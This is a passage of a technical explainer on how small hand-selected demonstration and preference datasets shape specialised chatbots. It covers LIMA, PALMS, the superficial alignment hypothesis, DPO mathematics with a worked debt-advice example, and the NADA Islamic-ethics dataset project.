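# Small hand-selected preference sets for specialised chatbots: how they are built and used, and what they can and cannot capture

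## How a few thousand examples can change the way a chatbot talks

A specialised chatbot does one kind of work, such as tutoring, counselling, giving financial advice or answering questions within a religious or professional community. Its developers rarely build their own language model. They adjust the behaviour of a general one, often with a few thousand examples that people have written, edited, chosen or compared one by one. Such a collection, of a few hundred to about ten thousand examples, is a hand-selected set. It is tiny compared with the rest of a language model's training data, and since at least 2021 researchers have been measuring how much such a small set can change a model's behaviour.

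In pretraining, a language model processes terabytes of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer or add more questions like it, because web pages do both. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, in stages that Laubrock (2026) outlines for readers from psychology in *Represented but misread*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts with one answer each. Training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.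 Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs by comparing it with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model.

Language models now do much of the work in both stages. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. Generated data are training examples in which a language model wrote the conversations, the labels or both. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik speakers, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 40,000 examples in the manner of a patient schoolteacher, with plain language, metaphors and follow-up questions. Native speakers then checked several hundred of them and corrected or removed the bad ones.

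Even 40,000 is small by the standards of general post-training. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the original work on instruction fine-tuning used 62 datasets and around a million instruction-response pairs. The supervised stage of a current recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), covers mathematics, coding, tool use, multi-turn dialogue, role-playing and safety, among other things. A team with a few thousand examples of its own will usually start from a model that has already had this general training.

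### Conduct, knowledge and an invented debt adviser

Small training sets are much better suited to changing a chatbot's conduct than its knowledge, meaning what it can get factually right or wrong. Conduct covers its tone in conversation and when it asks questions, refuses, corrects or hands over to a person. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide for researchers who study language and the mind, describes this kind of training as a way to adjust style and tone, and rates its capacity to add new facts as limited.

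*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compares two ways of giving a model new facts, fine-tuning on them and placing the relevant one in the prompt. The researchers used 100 news events from after the training data of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, ended. With a model they had already trained in multi-step reasoning, fine-tuning scored 81% on direct questions about the events and 55% on questions that needed one further step, while the prompt scored 86% and 71%. Both scores on direct questions are somewhat generous, because the researchers always put the right event in the prompt, which a real search system would not always do, and the fine-tuned model had practised on those same questions. With the plain base model, fine-tuning did better than the prompt on direct questions, at 65% against 49%, but neither method reached 40% on the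 harder ones. For a chatbot whose facts change every year, it still seems sensible to keep the facts in documents the chatbot can look up and use the hand-selected set to teach conduct.

In an invented example, a charity's advisers have put together 3,000 preference pairs for a debt-advice chatbot. The chatbot should ask questions before it advises, avoid moralising about spending, and hand over to a person when someone mentions self-harm. In one pair, a man writes that he is two months behind with the rent and that a credit-card company rings him every day. The rejected answer opens with a remark about living within one's means, then gives eight budgeting tips. The preferred answer asks whether the landlord has sent a formal notice, because losing the flat is the more immediate danger. Neither answer contains the current fee for an insolvency procedure, which the charity keeps in a document.

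### Why so little can be enough

A base model could reply to that man in many ways, because its pretraining text included scolding forum posts, solicitors' letters, leaflets from advice agencies and some writing by patient counsellors. Each of these manners already has some probability, so training only has to make the counsellor's manner the likely one rather than build it from nothing.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives this account of fine-tuning and tests it without changing the models' weights. The researchers prompted base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with a few well-chosen examples and hints about what the answer should contain. The resulting answers resembled those of post-trained models about as closely as post-trained models' answers resemble one another. The hints weaken the result a little, because they supplied some of the content that the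 experiment was supposed to find in the base model. But the base models could evidently adopt an assistant's manner without fine-tuning.

Training also favours style because every example in a hand-selected set adjusts the same weights. Subject matter changes from one example to the next, so adjustments for any one subject get little reinforcement, while every example reinforces a manner they all share. Three thousand pairs about debt cover little of the subject, but they can repeat a habit such as "ask first, don't lecture" thousands of times.

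### Two early experiments

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, reported work at OpenAI that used only 80 examples to adapt GPT-3, then a family of base models in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They picked eight sensitive categories, including abuse and self-harm, health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. For abuse and self-harm, the position was to oppose violence and encourage people at risk to seek help. They then wrote 70 questions on broad topics such as history, science and housing policy, and ten on categories in which the model had initially done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. An earlier attempt, in which one of the researchers wrote the answers, had produced substandard output.

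The figure of 70 came from a pilot in which Solaiman and Dennison gave the largest model increasing numbers of examples. The model's punctuation, the length of its answers and how often it answered the question at all mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. Because these are measures of form, the pilot did not establish that 60 examples are enough to instil a position, though people who cite the number tend to use it to support that claim.

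The method is a loop. Developers fine-tune the model, have it answer a separate set of validation questions, rate the answers, write new examples for whatever went wrong and train again. Solaiman and Dennison went round once. They used three measures on the final models:

- Human raters, who did not know which model had written an answer, scored its fit with the stated position from 1 to 5.
- An automatic service, the Perspective API, scored toxicity.
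- The researchers looked at which descriptive words the models most often attached to genders, religions and races.

For comparison they also fine-tuned models on 100 well-written snippets from books and Wikipedia that expressed no particular position.

Raters scored the models fine-tuned on the 80 examples higher than both the base and the comparison models, and the gain grew with model size. The comparison models scored between the other two on toxicity, so good prose accounts for part of that effect and the chosen content for the rest. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, which suggests that the models applied the positions to new questions. Scores on standard capability tests mostly stayed within one percentage point. Solaiman and Dennison speculated that models would need fewer examples as they grew larger.

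The gains were uneven. In the largest model, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.55 to 4.35 on questions about looks and likeability, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Some slurs disappeared from the word associations, but odd new biases appeared. Abuse and self-harm, the category that matters most for a chatbot that must refer people to human help, rose from 2.86 to 3.93. One answer rated near that average was to a child whose teacher was sexually abusing them. The base model had sided with the teacher. Most of the fine-tuned model's answer was right: it identified grooming and listed people to tell, including the police. But it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice, which could do real harm.

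Two years later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a general assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions and uniform answers, so they filtered out forum replies written in the first person and wrote their own answers in a consistent format, acknowledging the question before answering it.

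Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other systems on 300 prompts. They mostly preferred LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 generated examples. They judged LIMA equal or better in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through preference training, in 58% against Google's Bard, in 46% against Anthropic's Claude and in 43% against GPT-4, all in their April 2023 versions. They therefore preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's answers more closely and found that half were excellent and six failed the request.

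To find out what had made the difference, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the scores, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised them by half a point. With 2,000 examples from each site, training on Stack Exchange's varied questions produced higher scores than training on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. This last comparison is the weakest because, as they acknowledge, the two sites differ in more than variety.

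The most useful result for anyone building a small set is that adding 30 dialogues made LIMA much better at conversation. Its original 1,000 demonstrations were all single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it lost track of the conversation within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then trained again from the base model with the dialogues included, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. Excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small test, but that is a large change for 30 examples, and the model probably already had most of the ability to hold a conversation before it saw them.

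### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues turned this intuition into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is a subset of the ways the model could respond. If the claim holds, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, because it has little left to learn.

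LIMA's results fit the hypothesis but don't test it very hard, because the crowd workers and ChatGPT judged which answer looked better, and style can make an answer look better. A better test needs questions with correct answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems or 1,000 questions that need two steps of reasoning. They checked the answers for correctness and also had GPT-4o act as an LLM judge and pick the better of two models' answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which its answer is judged better.

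| Test | Correct after LIMA's examples | Correct after task examples | Judge chose LIMA-trained model | Judge chose task-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly chose the model that got six out of seven questions wrong. It did not make this mistake on the two-step questions, but the result still casts doubt on LIMA's finding that more data brought no improvement. LIMA used a language model as a grader too, and further data may have improved the answers in ways that such a grader does not notice.

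The same researchers sorted the errors of models trained on 100 examples, on 1,000 and on the full set. Formatting mistakes had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. Across four types of task and several model families, performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), so each doubling of the data multiplies the score by roughly the same factor. They tested this up to about 10,000 examples and concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

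This evidence is less decisive for stronger base models. *STAR-1* (2025), which trains reasoning models for safety with 1,000 examples, cites two projects that used similarly small sets to train reasoning itself. LIMO reached high mathematical performance with 817 examples and beat models trained on a hundred times more, while s1 reduced 59,000 reasoning examples to 1,000. If 817 examples can bring out competition-level mathematics, it cannot be a fixed law that style needs few examples and reasoning needs many. Whether training brings out an ability or teaches it depends on what the model already learned in pretraining, which has improved a good deal since Llama-3-8B.

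Part of the dispute is about words, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle that part. They replace "knowledge" and "format" with a length. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

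C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small patch to the weights, so seemingly unrelated methods can be compared by program length in bits. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, a short program is enough with a pretrained model, while a very long one would be needed without it.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 to 72.2% on the same kind of school mathematics, while none of the base models tested had reached 30% without help. The best scores on following checkable instructions about form required a little over 1.25 megabytes. LIMA's training set of 750,000 tokens would be perhaps three megabytes of plain text before compression, so hand-selected sets are about the right size for this kind of work. Prompts worked best at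 the shortest program lengths, training on a subset of examples at middle lengths, and patches to the weights at the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A short program may reach a good score, while the last few points may require a much longer one. I don't think this refutes the objection, since a developer who needs those last points still needs the longer program. The lengths are also only upper bounds, because nobody can compute the true minimum.

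Measurements taken after post-training matter more for a specialised chatbot, because it usually starts from a finished assistant. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about three megabytes to reach its best score on instruction-following tests. After post-training, anything beyond roughly a kilobyte made little difference. Some of this reduction may have occurred because the post-training data included the training material for these tests.

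*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models token by token, counting how often two models would choose a different next token after the same text. An instruction-tuned model and its base model disagreed less and less as an answer went on. Once the opening had set the manner, the base model continued much as the tuned model did. Disagreement between ordinary models and a reasoning model, which writes out long deliberations before it answers, fell to about 20% of tokens and then rose back to around 30%. Model size does not explain the gap, since a large and a small reasoning model agreed closely throughout.

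*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the shallow part of post-training by changing only the last layer of the network, which turns internal states into tokens. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but fell short in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the choice of the last layer is arbitrary, and show that other methods achieve more with fewer bits. Their objection applies to the claim about mathematics but doesn't undermine the finding about toxic language.

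### Which conduct needs only selecting

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability that a model has from teaching one that it lacks, and notes that scores can rise with more data in both cases. Developers therefore cannot tell from rising scores which is happening. They cannot tell from the training method either, because good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced on its own, according to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026). Developers have to check separately for each behaviour whether training elicited it or taught it.

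Not moralising seems like the easy behaviour to teach the invented debt adviser. It is a matter of tone, pretraining text contains plenty of advice that does not moralise, and all 3,000 pairs can reinforce it. The results on format, toxic language and the opening tokens of an answer also suggest this. However, PALMS and LIMA trained on demonstrations, while the invented charity has preference pairs. To stay close to the evidence, the charity could use the preferred answers as demonstrations.

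Teaching a chatbot to ask before advising is harder, and the best evidence comes from tutoring. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on transcripts from an archive of 100,000 hours of one-to-one teaching, far more than any hand-selected set. Human tutors in the archive averaged 72 words a turn, and about one and a half questions in turns that contained any. Most off-the-shelf models used 150–300 words and asked three or four questions. Training corrected these habits quickly. The models took significantly longer to get better at finding out about the student's background and goals, and even after fine-tuning they uncovered far less than the human tutors had. A chatbot can thus learn to end on a single short question well before it learns to ask the right one. Perczel and colleagues also blame the models' habits on earlier post-training, in which annotators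 were told to give complete answers in as few turns as possible. If they are right, the invented debt adviser starts with a habit that training on its 3,000 pairs must first undo.

A handful of examples should be enough to teach a chatbot the wording for handing a conversation over to a person. Recognising when to do so is harder because it takes judgement. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and the model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it did worse when the bad intent was only implied. When asked how to quieten a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, it recommended a drug and discussed the dose. People in debt who are thinking of suicide may hint at it just as indirectly.

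Laubrock's experiments suggest how a small set could make such a judgement worse. The task was to tell whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could tell the two apart from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on chat messages, apparently because cues that suggest AI writing in news suggest human writing in chat. Detecting AI authorship is very different from recognising distress, so this is only an analogy. But if the invented charity took all its self-harm examples from long written enquiries and its users typed short messages, correct labels alone would not guarantee that the chatbot handed over the right people.

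## What training does with a preferred and a rejected answer

Supervised fine-tuning makes a good answer more probable. DPO only widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and it can do that while making both less probable.

### From a choice to a loss

To train on choices, developers need a formula that connects a choice to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt x and answers A and B:

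P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. A preference pair normally records only which answer won, so a pair that split the charity's advisers three to two counts the same as one they all agreed on.

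The older method trains a reward model to estimate r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. They began with the same goal as the older method, which is to raise the average reward while penalising the chatbot for drifting away from the reference model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this solution gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

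r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

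- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the whole answer y, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. θ stands for the chatbot's weights.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Each log-ratio in the loss measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from its starting point, which is its probability under the reference model. The margin is β times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios. Without the reference model, an answer made of short, common phrases would start with an advantage because it was already probable.

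### One pair worked through

Before training, the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 for the invented pair about the man who is two months behind with his rent. The margin is therefore 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer, which asks about a formal notice, and −1 for the rejected one, which moralises and lists eight tips. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was before training, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens long, each token is on average only about 5% more probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The modelled preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

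Each training step combines an upward push on the log-probability of the preferred answer with a downward push on that of the rejected one. Both pushes have a weight of σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows:

| Difference between log-ratios (β = 0.1) | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight on the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
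| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Training gives more weight to pairs where the chatbot favours the rejected answer or only slightly favours the preferred one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Some methods of selecting examples also rank pairs by how much the chatbot favours one answer over the other.

If β were 1 instead of the table's 0.1, a difference of 3 would already produce a margin of 3, and the pair would have almost no further effect on training. A higher β therefore keeps the chatbot closer to the reference model. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends starting with a β of around 1, but its own example uses 0.1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that lower values generally improve results until the model starts giving extreme probabilities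 to a few tokens and its quality collapses.

### How much the preferred answer matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. Their theory begins with the model that would minimise the DPO loss. If π_w is the distribution of preferred answers to a prompt and π_l that of rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, this model is:

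π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. If no preferred answer contains something, changing how often the rejected answers include it has little effect. When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained model would reproduce the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve.

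The limit is less firm at the values of β that people use. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones becomes 1,024 times as probable. The ideal model would exaggerate the preferred answers instead of copying them, though real training runs stop well short of this ideal.

If developers keep the preferred answers fixed but continually draw new rejected answers from the chatbot as it trains, DPO becomes roughly SFT with a restraint that keeps the model near its reference. Training the model to make its own random answers less likely has almost no effect on average, because the changes cancel out, while the training towards the preferred answers still has its effect.

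Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on about 41,600 prompts from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt by quality. The clearest differences appeared on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test marked by an LLM judge, where the model scored 12.7 before DPO. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, the score rose from 25.8 with a low-quality preferred answer to 36.5 with the best. Varying the rejected answer had less effect, with scores between 33.6 and 36.5 when the best answer was always preferred. A second dataset of 4,603 prompts, closer in size to a hand-selected set, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

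Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the same model on preferred answers from a model with 3 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 1.5 billion. Its average score over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on a dataset whose preferred answers came from much stronger models. They found that better preferred answers stopped helping much once they matched the trained model's own level, but that a larger difference in quality within pairs helped, up to a point.

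The two results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the eleven tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and Pan and colleagues also found that the preferred answers made little difference in those areas. A conversation test is closer to what a specialised chatbot needs, although LLM judges can favour style over substance. If the invented charity has limited time, it should probably spend more of it on the preferred answers, but the rejected ones need care too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests one reason. In DPO, the push towards preferred answers accounted for most of the effect, but later in training the push away from rejected ones also shaped behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

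### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example, changing the log-ratios from +2 and −1 to −5 and −8 would leave the margin at 0.3 and the loss at 0.554, but the preferred answer would be less than a hundredth as probable as it was before training.

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is often harmless, because the probability may go to paraphrases of the preferred answer. But when they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

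This happens because the model has a vector for each token, and a DPO step moves its internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference. The remainder can then make words with the opposite meaning more likely.

Something similar happens with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers, and it predicted which groups of pairs would most lower the probability of the preferred answers when used for training. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict this. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. The invented charity's example may therefore be at risk, because its preferred answer is a short question and its rejected answer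 is a list of eight budgeting tips.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the sole aim of making it refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and for over 70% of requests both were refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The invented charity could have the same problem if it wrote many self-harm pairs in which both answers hand over to a person and the preferred one is just kinder. Pairs in which only the preferred answer hands over should be safer.

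Razin and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals further. They could keep up to 15% before refusals fell again. This filtering would leave the invented charity with 150 to 450 of its 3,000 pairs, so the SFT term looks like the better first step. The charity may need neither remedy, since a human-labelled set of answers from varied models caused no drop.

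### Rejected answers from another model

Rafailov and colleagues' standard method samples both answers from the reference model. A team with a hand-selected set may instead use preferred answers written by experts and rejected answers taken from another chatbot. The model being trained may already assign those rejected answers a very low probability.

Pushing down rejected answers that are already improbable can do harm through the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to 1. When training lowers the score of one token, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probability, so the most probable token's score rises most. If the rejected token already had almost no probability, the most probable token's gain has to come from the other tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy answers,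 and reduces it by making the rejected answers more probable before DPO begins.

Suppose the invented charity took its rejected answers from a chatbot that scolds, while its own chatbot never scolds but tends to give eight tips. Training against the scolding could make the eight tips even more likely, and the question that the advisers wanted less likely. Training towards the preferred answer works against this, and which effect is stronger would depend on the model and the pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the training against rejected answers only when they are already very improbable, because the others still provide useful information.

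Geng and colleagues got their good results with pairs written entirely by other models, so such pairs can work. But when both answers came from models much stronger than the one in training, two of their datasets left it worse than before. The probability of both answers fell, and they suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected answers from the model itself, raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. It would make sense for the invented charity to collect at least some rejected answers by running its own chatbot on the prompts.

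### A test with 97, 65 and 325 pairs

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tried DPO with far fewer pairs than these. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The preferred answer was Shakespeare's own continuation. For the rejected answer, they had the model write ten continuations and removed those too far from the original or too close to it. Of the rest, they used the one that matched the original least.

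They built three sets this way. The first reused the 131 sonnets from supervised training and produced 97 pairs. For the second, they held half the sonnets out of supervised training and used those as prompts, which produced 65 pairs. The third, the augmented set, included up to five rejected continuations for each of the same 65 prompts. The score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original.

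| Pairs | Prompts | Best score | Gain over SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97 | 97, already used in SFT | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65, new | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| 325 | the same 65 | 41.46 | 0 |

Even the two gains may be noise, since the scores of Feng and Yang's best supervised model had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 20 random seeds. They also used only 12 poems to pick the best of several rounds of training, which tends to inflate the result. With the augmented set, the best score came before any preference training.

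Their explanation is that training became unstable because the model kept seeing the same prompts with slightly different rejected answers. This is plausible, but the augmented set differed in other ways too. Its extra rejected continuations were closer to Shakespeare's than those in the 65-pair set, so the contrast within pairs was weaker, and each round of training used five times as many pairs. The loss they print also omits the reference model. If they trained with that version, nothing kept the model close to its starting point.

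The result is still a reason not to count extra rejected answers as new examples. Six hundred enquiries with five rejected answers each would give the invented charity 3,000 pairs but only 600 situations. Another experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence for variety, though it used supervised training. On a task of spotting questions with the same meaning, a model trained with two passes over 283,000 examples scored 86.2, while one trained with ten passes over a tenth as many scored 82.3 after about the same training time.

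We can learn little about a chatbot's conduct from the sonnets. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and after supervised training it still wrote lines like "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs", so it had little ability for a small preference set to bring out. The score also treats one text as correct, so a good sonnet in different words would score badly. The same scoring would work poorly for a debt adviser, who can ask a good question in many ways.

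### What a demonstration teaches and what a pair teaches

Training on a demonstration makes every feature of the answer more likely. If the invented charity used its preferred answer about the rent as a demonstration, the chatbot would become more likely to ask about a formal notice, and also to copy the answer's length, greeting and spelling. When training uses a pair, the effects of whatever the two answers share largely cancel out, so a pair in which both answers begin with the same greeting teaches almost nothing about greetings.

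A pair can therefore isolate the one thing the advisers objected to, but only if the answers differ in little else. If the preferred answers are always shorter, the chatbot also learns to be brief. Making the answers more alike prevents these unintended lessons but can increase the risk of displacement. This trade-off has no neat solution, so it makes sense to vary incidental features, such as length, across the set and keep the important difference large.

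A preference pair also gives the model a direction to move in but no stopping point. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. SFT can overshoot too, as it did when training on answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6. But only DPO moved the model away from the answers marked as preferred. Similarly, pairs in which the preferred answer asks one question and the rejected one asks none could train a debt-advice chatbot to ask far too many.

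For very small sets, demonstrations seem to be the better use of effort. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and pairs, starting from base models with under 10 billion parameters. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Above that, mixtures containing more pairs usually won. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, matched 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. DPO without demonstrations did poorly, especially in mathematics. A finished assistant has already had supervised training, so the invented charity risks less by skipping that stage.

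Even so, OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO, and the charity could do this without writing anything new. It should also test the chatbot between the two stages. In the UltraFeedback experiments by Pan and colleagues, SFT on the best answers alone scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, and the best DPO run without on-policy data scored 36.5. The rejected answers might add as little for the debt adviser.

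## How experts build a set: one project from first prompt to final test

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes NADA (Normative Alignment Data), a set meant to make a chatbot answer in keeping with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law, on subjects that include medicine and politics as well as religion. The researchers do not claim that it represents what Muslims in general believe. Seven scholars worked for about a year to produce its 2,782 expert demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers then trained one model on the demonstrations alone and another on the same demonstrations plus the pairs, so comparing the two shows what the pairs added.

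Each of the seven scholars had a doctorate or was working towards one. They formed three teams, each under a senior scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience, and the project paid them per example. Over the year, the scholars produced an average of about eight demonstrations each per week.

Some projects run out of expert time much earlier. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed developers who wanted a chatbot that used sound teaching practice. They had experts hold example dialogues with a simulator, which proved useful for evaluation but were too few and too alike for fine-tuning. The developers generated more dialogues and trained the model on them, but only had time to check the trained model's output, not the generated dialogues.

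### Principles before examples

NADA's senior scholars wrote down principles and refined them as they worked. An answer had to be accurate and keep facts, moral judgements and historical observations separate. Where the question called for it, the answer also had to reason from the Islamic tradition, not just add a reference to an argument built on other premises. The invented debt charity would have a similar problem if its chatbot promised not to judge users and then lectured them about their spending.

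Many of the principles concern disagreement. If scholars differ on a question, the answer should set out the recognised positions and distinguish broad consensus from majority and minority views. Where the tradition leaves room for personal choice, the chatbot may decline to prescribe anything. If a question assumes a particular idea of autonomy or harm, the answer can point this out and restate the issue in the framework's own terms.

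### Searching for failures

To find prompts, the scholars typed questions into a platform that showed answers from three models side by side, in random order. One was a commercial frontier model. The other two ran locally, including the one the project meant to train. The developers had considered showing more models, but the answers were often long and comparing so many tired the scholars.

The scholars drew questions from their own fields, from public debate and from what people ask in classrooms and community settings. Sometimes a scholar chose a behaviour first and then wrote a question that called for it, such as one that a model could answer well only by separating consensus from legitimate disagreement. Wording also mattered, because phrasing the same issue differently could lead a model to reason quite differently.

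The scholars labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable. More than one model failed on most of the prompts they kept. Of the 2,243 prompts used in preference pairs, 93% have at least two rejected answers. Another 303 prompts in the demonstration set are exceptions to the rule, with no answer marked unacceptable.

### Writing answers and collecting pairs

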